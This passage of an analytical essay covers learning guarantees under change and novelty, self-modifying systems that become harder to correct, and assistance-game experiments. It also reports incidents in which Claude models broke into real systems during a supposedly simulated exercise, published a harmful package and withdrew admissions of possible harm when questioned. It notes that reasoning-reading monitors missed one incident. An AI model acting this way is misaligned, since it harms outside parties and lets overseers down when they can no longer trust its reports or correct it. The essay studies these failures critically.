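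Change can even preserve a robot's deference. In the earlier off-switch calculation, a robot took readings of an action's value, U, with a typical error of 2, and after 63 readings it had almost no reason to wait for approval. If U itself drifts by a typical 0.58 between readings, the standard deviation of the robot's estimate never falls below 1. Whenever that estimate is 1, waiting is still worth 0.083, however long the robot has been learning. This holds only if the robot accounts for the drift; if it treats U as constant, its confidence grows exactly as before.

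Many systems do not adapt once they are in use. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that designers typically stop an agent's learning before deploying it as a fixed policy.

### Worlds bigger than the learner

Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis holds that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it does better to keep a rough solution that suits its current surroundings. This is a reason to expect that agents will have to keep adapting as those surroundings change. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), a macroeconomics paper, suggests that real economies are big worlds for the people in them.

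*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) turned the hypothesis into a theorem by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment is a computer that can run any program by applying the same local rule everywhere, like the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a finite patch of this environment. The size of the patch limits the agent's capacity, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. For example, a patch of 20 cells that are each on or off has about a million possible states. If its input never changes, its behaviour must start repeating within about a million steps.

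They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for agents with a goal they call interactivity. An agent scores highly on it if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, they measure this as the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus the error of the version that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two errors are equal and it scores zero, so the theorem is close to true by construction. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal must keep learning.

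The experiments show that continual learning is hard to sustain. Agents could observe only their own actions. Deep networks with purely linear layers maintained their interactivity, and larger ones did better, while ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed. A guarantee that a system will track a changing world requires the system to remain able to learn for as long as the world keeps changing.

### Possibilities the learner has never considered

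MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that an agent that is part of its world can't represent every possible world. The agent may therefore eventually have to add a possibility it hadn't considered. Bayes' rule can't add new possibilities, so the agent needs another method to supplement it.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one. When someone becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If π₀ is the old belief, π₁ the new one, and E and F are events the person could already describe, then

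π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F).

Suppose the robot thinks a sheet of paper is rubbish with probability 0.6 and a tax record with probability 0.4. It then learns that old letters exist and assigns probability 0.25 to the sheet being one. The other two probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.30, so rubbish is still one and a half times as likely as a tax record. The rule doesn't specify how to choose the 0.25.

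Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of a new link between a known act and a known consequence, where the person sees that something they had ruled out is possible. The robot may know about shredding and about losing a lawsuit without knowing that shredding a contract could lead to losing one.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes two ways of becoming more aware. An expansion adds new possibilities, while a refinement divides existing ones more finely. Suppose the robot hears "stop" and concludes that the odds are 4 to 1 that its owner wants the papers kept. It then discovers that the owner has a dog, and that "stop" may have been meant for the dog. If the robot treats this discovery as a refinement, the rule keeps the odds at 4 to 1, although the evidence for them has weakened. If it instead treats the discovery as an expansion, gives the new possibilities a probability of one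 half, and considers both wishes equally likely within them, the probability that the owner wants the papers kept falls from 0.8 to 0.65. That seems more sensible, but the rule does not determine which description the robot should use.

The catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of has no content, so it doesn't assign any probability to the evidence. A designer who adds it to prepare for surprises has to choose that probability, and the choice can determine the outcome.

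The learner that watches a fair coin while considering only biases of 0.6 and 0.3 could be given a catch-all hypothesis with a prior of 1 percent. If the designer has the catch-all assign heads and tails 0.5 each, it matches the coin exactly, and after 1,000 flips with 500 heads it is millions of times as probable as the 0.6 hypothesis. But a cautious designer might assign heads and tails 0.4 each and reserve 0.2 for outcomes nobody has imagined. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds of the catch-all relative to the 0.6 hypothesis would then fall by a factor of more than 600 million. By Berk's theorem, the learner ends up with whichever hypothesis predicts best, and this catch-all predicts worse than the 0.6 hypothesis because it reserves probability for outcomes that never occur.

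The learner also needs to know how good or bad an unforeseen outcome would be. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a probability to such a discovery and a utility to what they find. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, an action is worth 1 if nothing unforeseen happens, and there is a 1 percent chance that something will. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the unforeseen outcome is better than −99. A designer can make the learner as timid or bold as they like by choosing that utility, but they can't tell from data about familiar outcomes which choice is right.

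It is easier to form beliefs about how often something new will turn up. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who draws objects one at a time, some of a kind never seen before. Reverse Bayesianism here requires that drawing a new kind leave the relative likelihoods of the known kinds unchanged. Under one standard statistical rule that satisfies this, draw number t has probability θ/(θ + t − 1) of being a new kind, where θ is a positive constant. With θ = 1, the probability is 1/t. The model thus assumes that new kinds become rarer at a particular rate, which may not hold in the world.

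### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's goal can also lose its meaning when the agent adopts a new model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the model.

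One way around this is to define the agent's goal in terms of what it perceives, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one and use the old values. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

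The method looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make each model a good simulation of the other. It translates a place into the other model, takes a step there, translates the result back, and compares it with taking the step directly. It also compares what the agent would see. The score is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence for both directions, and lower is better. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points. The second column below gives its best translation, and the other two apply it to de Blanc's goal and to a second goal added here:

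| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, since the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It is less clear whether the second goal does. Old place 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. If the designers chose it because there is a power socket two steps from the left, the agent should now stand at place 3, but the translation sends it to place 4. The structure of the two models does not include the designers' reason for choosing the goal.

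De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the old model was roughly right, so that a close translation exists. A guarantee that an agent will learn the world correctly may therefore provide little information about what the agent will pursue afterwards, unless its goal is preserved through each change of model.

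### How fast novelty has to slow down

Even a learner that handles each new situation well once someone has explained it may not survive long enough to hear the explanation. Suppose that each step brings a new kind of situation with probability 0.001, and that acting alone in one is fatal with probability 0.01. Familiar kinds are safe. The chance of dying at any step is then 0.00001, and the chance of surviving a million steps is

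(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005.

The outcome is very different if novelty becomes rarer:

| Chance of a new kind at step t | New kinds expected in a million steps | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | effectively 0 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the chance falls as 1/t, the agent still dies eventually, because the expected number of new kinds grows without limit. But that number grows so slowly that the agent has an even chance of surviving about 10³⁰ steps. If the chance falls as 1/t², the agent can expect to meet fewer than two new kinds ever, and it survives forever with probability 0.98.

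Asking a mentor can remove the danger, but the agent has to keep asking as new kinds appear. If they appear at a constant rate of 0.001 per step, an agent that wants a 99 percent chance of surviving a million steps must ask about 999 of every 1,000 new kinds. For the same chance over ten million steps, it must ask about 9,999 of every 10,000. Its requests therefore never become rarer than about one per thousand steps, so in this world an agent cannot have lasting safety if its requests for help die away.

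The agent also has to notice that a situation is new. If it recognises 99 percent of new kinds of situation and asks about each one it recognises, it survives a million steps with probability 0.90 and ten million with probability 0.37.

Several of the theorems about mentors do guarantee that requests for help dwindle. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent almost never defers in the limit. This is possible because its models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, so the agent can use a model it has come to trust to predict what the mentor would do even in a new situation. Plaut and colleagues instead limit how spread out the situations can be. For any fixed penalty, Golden Handcuffs protects only against unprecedented events that a short program can identify, and there are finitely many short programs.

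The Bayesian prediction bound shows how much surprise realizability allows. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−100), the learner's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 100 bits over all time. Suppose each new kind of situation costs the learner at least one bit that the true hypothesis would have saved. On average there can be at most 100 such situations, which at a rate of 0.001 takes about 100,000 steps. If they keep arriving at that rate, no hypothesis with that much prior weight can be true. (New situations that even the true hypothesis treats as chance don't count against the limit, and a well-informed agent would keep asking about them if asking helped.)

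An agent also cannot safely infer that novelty has ended because none has appeared for a while. If new kinds arrive at a constant rate of 0.0003 per step, there is about a 5 percent chance that none will appear in 10,000 steps. Over the next million steps, the agent would meet about 300 new kinds, and its chance of surviving them alone would be about 5 percent.

### Systems that change how they learn

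Almost every convergence result assumes a fixed learning rule. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) ask what happens when a system can rewrite that rule. They call a system teachable if, after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions in a general way. A system that behaves well today may no longer be teachable.

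A system that modifies itself might discard concepts that don't help with its task, and so lose the ability to represent what a correction is about. It might also become less sensitive to corrections, or adopt a policy of rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. For example, if each self-edit halves the weight it gives human feedback, then after ten edits a correction has 1/1,024 of its original effect. The system would still process the feedback, and could still do well on familiar tests. A system that gets more reward when it ignores interruptions may drift this way through ordinary optimisation, without any wish to resist people.

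Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small classification task. They stopped training one learner at a fixed budget and let another continue to 2.4 times that amount. Accuracy barely differed, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. After both received the same limited set of corrections, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second, about 12 percent less. This is weak evidence, because the reported uncertainty on each gain is more than 0.3 points. Neither learner modified itself. The experiment shows at most that longer training can make a system slightly harder to correct, and Wang and colleagues present it as a toy example.

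Wang and colleagues' proposals are more useful than their experiment. Before accepting a self-edit, a developer could apply a fixed batch of corrections to the edited system and measure how much the system changes. An edit would have to pass this test as well as improve performance. Developers could also reserve some of a system's capacity for corrections and keep ordinary training from using it up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both proposals fail if the system can edit the test, so the test has to be kept where the system can't change it.

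### What undecidability rules out

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no such check can give a lasting guarantee. It represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program into its next version. It assumes that the next version's behavior depends only on the current version's behavior, that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status.

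The proof applies Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. "Keeps its safety status under Φ" is such a property, because some programs have it and others do not.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will remain so, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but neither conclusion follows. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its next version answers at most the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always replies "it will not remain safe" is always right. The first conclusion holds for some other rules for producing the next version, such as one under which the next version fails if the current one would ever give a particular answer.

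Proofs about particular systems are still possible without a general procedure. For example, a heating controller might rewrite its schedule every night but have a last step that no version can alter. That step limits the setting to between 10 and 25 degrees and chooses 18 if the rest of the program has not produced a setting within a second. Every version can be different, yet a short proof shows that none will set the heating to 40. The theorem doesn't apply, because this kind of self-modification never turns a safe controller into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ avoids the problem and that one fixed, finite system can be checked, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. He regards the restrictions as a loss of generality, but a designer may be glad to accept them.

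His result about testing is harder to avoid. A program can behave well on any finite set of test inputs and badly elsewhere, and successive versions can do the same as the set grows. This applies to any verifier that relies on tests alone, but not to one that reads the program and proves something about it. He also argues that an AI supervisor would need to be as general as the system it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. But the supervised system could supply a proof with each proposed change, and a simple program can check proofs that it could not have found itself.

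The remaining difficulty is stating the property. A temperature limit is easy to define, but enforcing "does not harm people" would require the last step to detect harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Nayebi's shutdown proof avoids part of the problem by assuming that new agents copy the safety utilities exactly.

### Restricting actions when change is too fast

A more modest approach lets a system act freely only while it can keep up with change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares how much the world is about to change with how much change the learner has coped with before. One network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the current and forecast points, A, measures the adaptation required. The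 learner's capacity, C, is a cautious estimate, based on earlier training runs, of the largest shift after which it returned to safe behaviour in time.

If A/C is above 1, the system lowers the amount of risk it will accept in an action:

threshold = τ₀ − λ × (A/C − 1),

where τ₀ is the normal threshold and λ sets how sharply it falls. With τ₀ = 0.10, λ = 0.1, A = 3 and C = 2, the threshold drops from 0.10 to 0.05. A shield replaces any action above the threshold with the least risky permitted one, or with a cautious fallback if none qualifies. The system can also penalise risky actions during learning.

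Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing. Violations included collisions and dangerously small gaps. In the 1,000 steps after a change, the violation rate was 6.9 percent without the method and 4.4 percent with both the shield and the penalty. The shield alone did better on longer-term violations, with a rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent without the method.

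The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each of those 1,000-step windows contained hundreds of further changes. The results therefore describe driving in constantly changing traffic and can't show how well the car recovers from a single shift. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully report how well the cars did their task, which matters because a car can avoid many violations by hardly moving.

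If the risk estimates rank actions correctly, up to a bounded error, the theory guarantees that replacing a forbidden action with the least risky permitted one does not increase the predicted risk of the next step. The method also depends on recognising novelty, as does the guarantee that requests for help will die away. If the network that summarises experience cannot represent a new kind of danger, the forecast distance may stay small, leaving the threshold unchanged. If the learner has become harder to teach since the training runs, C will overstate how much change it can handle.

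## Evidence from simulations, studies with people and deployed systems

Theorems establish what follows if a learner's hypotheses include the truth, but not how often they do or how much goes wrong when they don't. A simulation can measure how much goes wrong, because its designer knows what the learner is missing, but only for the errors the designer chose to build in. In experiments with real people instead of simulated ones, the learner's model of human behaviour is almost certainly wrong to some degree, and the results show whether that matters.

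### Robots that leave out a feature

Milli and colleagues, whose theorems relate a robot's obedience to how much it has learned, also simulated their robot. In each round, the human could order any of ten actions. Ten features described each action, and θ consisted of ten weights, one per feature. The simulation drew the feature values and weights at random. The simulated human was noisily rational, ordering an action worth v with probability proportional to exp(v/2). The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable, without using a prior.

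With the right features, the robot behaved as the theorems predict: it got more reward than a blindly obedient robot and obeyed less as it learned. When the human made more errors, the robot learned more slowly because each order carried less information, but its eventual advantage over the obedient robot was larger.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the highest possible advantage.

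Suppose the household robot's owner tells it to clear seven piles of paper and to leave three others, which contain old letters. If tidiness is the robot's only feature, it cannot tell the piles apart. The best explanation it can find is that the owner likes clear desks and gives the wrong order three times in ten. It therefore clears all ten piles, disobeying three orders the owner meant. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the folders, does less harm. The robot may at first give colour too much weight, since an extra feature makes it easier to find a reason for any order, but further orders will push that weight towards zero.

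Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This is sensible, but it helps only if the extra features include the missing one, so adding colours won't help a designer who never thought of letters.

Misjudging how noisy the human is turned out to be harmless for a maximum-likelihood robot. As in the earlier case of a wrong β, the robot gets only the scale of the weights wrong, so it takes the same actions. The Bayesian robot is the best possible one when its model is right, but this error can change its actions because its prior also influences the estimate.

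Milli and colleagues also simulated their proposal that a robot act on its own judgement only after its model has passed a test. The test covered the first ten orders. For each, the robot fitted the weights to that order alone and checked whether it would then have obeyed. With the right features it nearly always would have, because a single order is easy to explain. A robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

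The test catches large omissions but not small ones. A robot with a single feature can explain an order only if the chosen action has the highest or lowest score of the ten on that feature, so it cannot explain most orders that depend on the other nine features. But with nine features, barring exact coincidences, each of the ten actions is the best under some set of weights. A robot that is missing one feature in ten therefore passes the test perfectly, however much the human cares about that feature. The robot also never repeats the test, so it would not notice if the human took up collecting letters a year later. Milli and colleagues add that the test relies on a property of maximum likelihood, and that it is unclear what the Bayesian robot could use instead.

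The simulated human makes exactly the errors the formula specifies, and no round affects the next. Under these assumptions, the results show which way each error shifts the robot's behavior, but they can't show how often real designers leave out something important.

In later simulations, both the agent and its overseer learn. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained two language models, one as the agent and one in the role of its human overseer, to coordinate on when to ask and when to intervene. Safety violations in the simulated tasks fell.

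### An assistant that has to work out which house to build

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10^400. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan of the house. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block correctly adds 1 to the shared reward, and doing it incorrectly subtracts 1.

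The assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house, and predicts the person's next move. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, and uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each sequence will bring.

PPO, a standard training method, failed at the same game. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Defining the right game evidently doesn't ensure that training will find a good way to play it. Rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more helpful, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might have an incentive to prevent the person from building.

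Training an assistant also requires a simulated person, and the choice of simulated person greatly affected how well the assistant performed. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, two of which acted almost optimally. These two finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people, and the assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated people. Simulated people that only imitated recordings of five real players predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with a hybrid that planned ahead while staying close to the recorded behaviour. Many theorems about assistance assume that the person is rational or errs according to a simple formula, but in this game that assumption produced a less useful assistant.

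Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. The participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90 percent confidence interval |
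|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions to finish with the assistant from the assistance game than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, when a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke several others that were wrong in the same way. The theory predicts this behaviour because the assistant treats a correction as evidence about the goal. The study had only sixteen participants, but the gap between the two trained assistants is large. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, because that method, the usual one for chatbots, does not transfer easily to this game.

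All four conditions held for the goal itself. Every house was a grid of the ten block types, and the network assigned a probability to each type at every position, so the assistant could always represent the right house. Each block the person placed was evidence about the plan, and a finished house would reveal all of it. The plan never changed. A misplaced block lost a point, but either player could remove it.

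The assistant's model of the person was inevitably wrong, but the assistant was still useful, which is encouraging for assistance games. However, the experiment does not show what would happen if a participant wanted something the grid could not represent, such as a garden beyond its edge, or changed their mind about the house halfway through. It also does not show whether the assistant would defer to someone whose wishes it had misunderstood, because the game has no off switch.

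### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Language models in use today do not implement the agents in the theorems, because they don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses or calculate a posterior by Bayes' rule. So their failures can illustrate what the assumptions rule out, but don't test the proofs.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise and said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models encountered a lot of evidence that the systems were real, and in the two cases Anthropic examined most closely on this point, they mostly explained it away.

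The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of the time. It took other signs that the systems were real as proof that the simulation was elaborate.

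Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies had not read that the exercise was a simulation, and they were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the issue unprompted. But enough evidence should outweigh even a justified prior. Suppose the prompt justified 99 percent confidence in a simulation, and each sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would raise the probability of the real internet from 1 percent to 91 percent.

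Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 percent some 180 actions later, and eventually to close to zero. The model admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that no operator would read (27 percent, against 13).

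Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At one point, when signs of a real system were added, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent. It took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time with or without those signs. It abandoned its route every time only when explicitly told that the target was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

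A well-calibrated agent would not need to be sure that the target is real before stopping. If there is a 5 percent chance that it is, going ahead is worthwhile only if the harm would be less than 19 times the benefit. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 to 2 percent or less when Anthropic asked why it was proceeding. Across all cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, this question led it to withdraw the admission in 56 percent and to stop or limit its actions in 7 percent.

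An internal research model at first tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It counted 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, while separate copies of the model counted 66 percent. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time.

The replica hypothesis creates an identifiability problem. Observations can't distinguish a perfect copy of the internet from the original, just as tosses can't distinguish a nickel from a dime with the same bias. Only the prior can then separate the two, and a sensible prior would give very little probability to someone having copied the entire internet for one exercise. Both models could consider the possibility that the internet was real, so realizability was not the obstacle.

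The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This may have been luck, because in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

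Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then ended the exercise in every replay that began when its original target went offline. This option gives a doubtful agent something safe to do, as the mentors do in the theorems. Once the model was already debating whether the internet was real, however, it ended the exercise within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

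Unlike the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target, so it was wrong about what people had authorised. It was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

It is unclear how much these models believed their own statements. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now considers that conclusion too strong because it relied on what Claude said about its beliefs. Tools for examining the models' internal activity provide weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. In a theorem, the agent's probabilities are part of the definition, but a designer who wants to know whether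 a real system is still uncertain enough to defer has to estimate its uncertainty from indirect evidence like this.

A learner's error can also spread to its overseers. Anthropic found that automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

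In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated. In this test they were correct, so the result gives little evidence about whether they would recognise the real internet.

### How often models guess

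Many of the guarantees that rely on a mentor require the agent to recognise when it is out of its depth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, gives a rough idea of how well language models do this. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

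A model that always admits ignorance scores 0 percent, and one that always answers wrongly when it doesn't know scores 100. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for several leading models in October. The last column here combines each rate with the model's accuracy:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
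|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

The figures for Opus 5.5's answers follow from its overall score of 48, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than either Gemini model but also more wrong ones. A user who could not check the answers might reasonably prefer a model that gave fewer of both.

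Newer models do not always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answers more questions correctly than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, but it also guesses at a higher rate. OpenAI's rate fell, however, from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent on the revised test in October.

A model with a high rate may still be able to tell when it is guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of success earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when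 the chance of success is above one half. The rate therefore counts both confident false beliefs and guesses that a model's training may have encouraged.

A low rate does not show good judgement either, because a model can achieve one by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 percent. The rate can also vary with how long a model reasons. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

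Nobody has shown that models guess at facts as often as they would act alone in unfamiliar situations. If the two rates did match, the difference between models would greatly affect an agent's chance of survival. In the earlier example, a new kind of situation arises once in a thousand steps, and acting alone in one is fatal one time in a hundred. An agent that failed to ask in 4 percent of new situations would survive a million steps with probability 0.67, while one that failed to ask in 50 percent would survive with probability of about 0.007.
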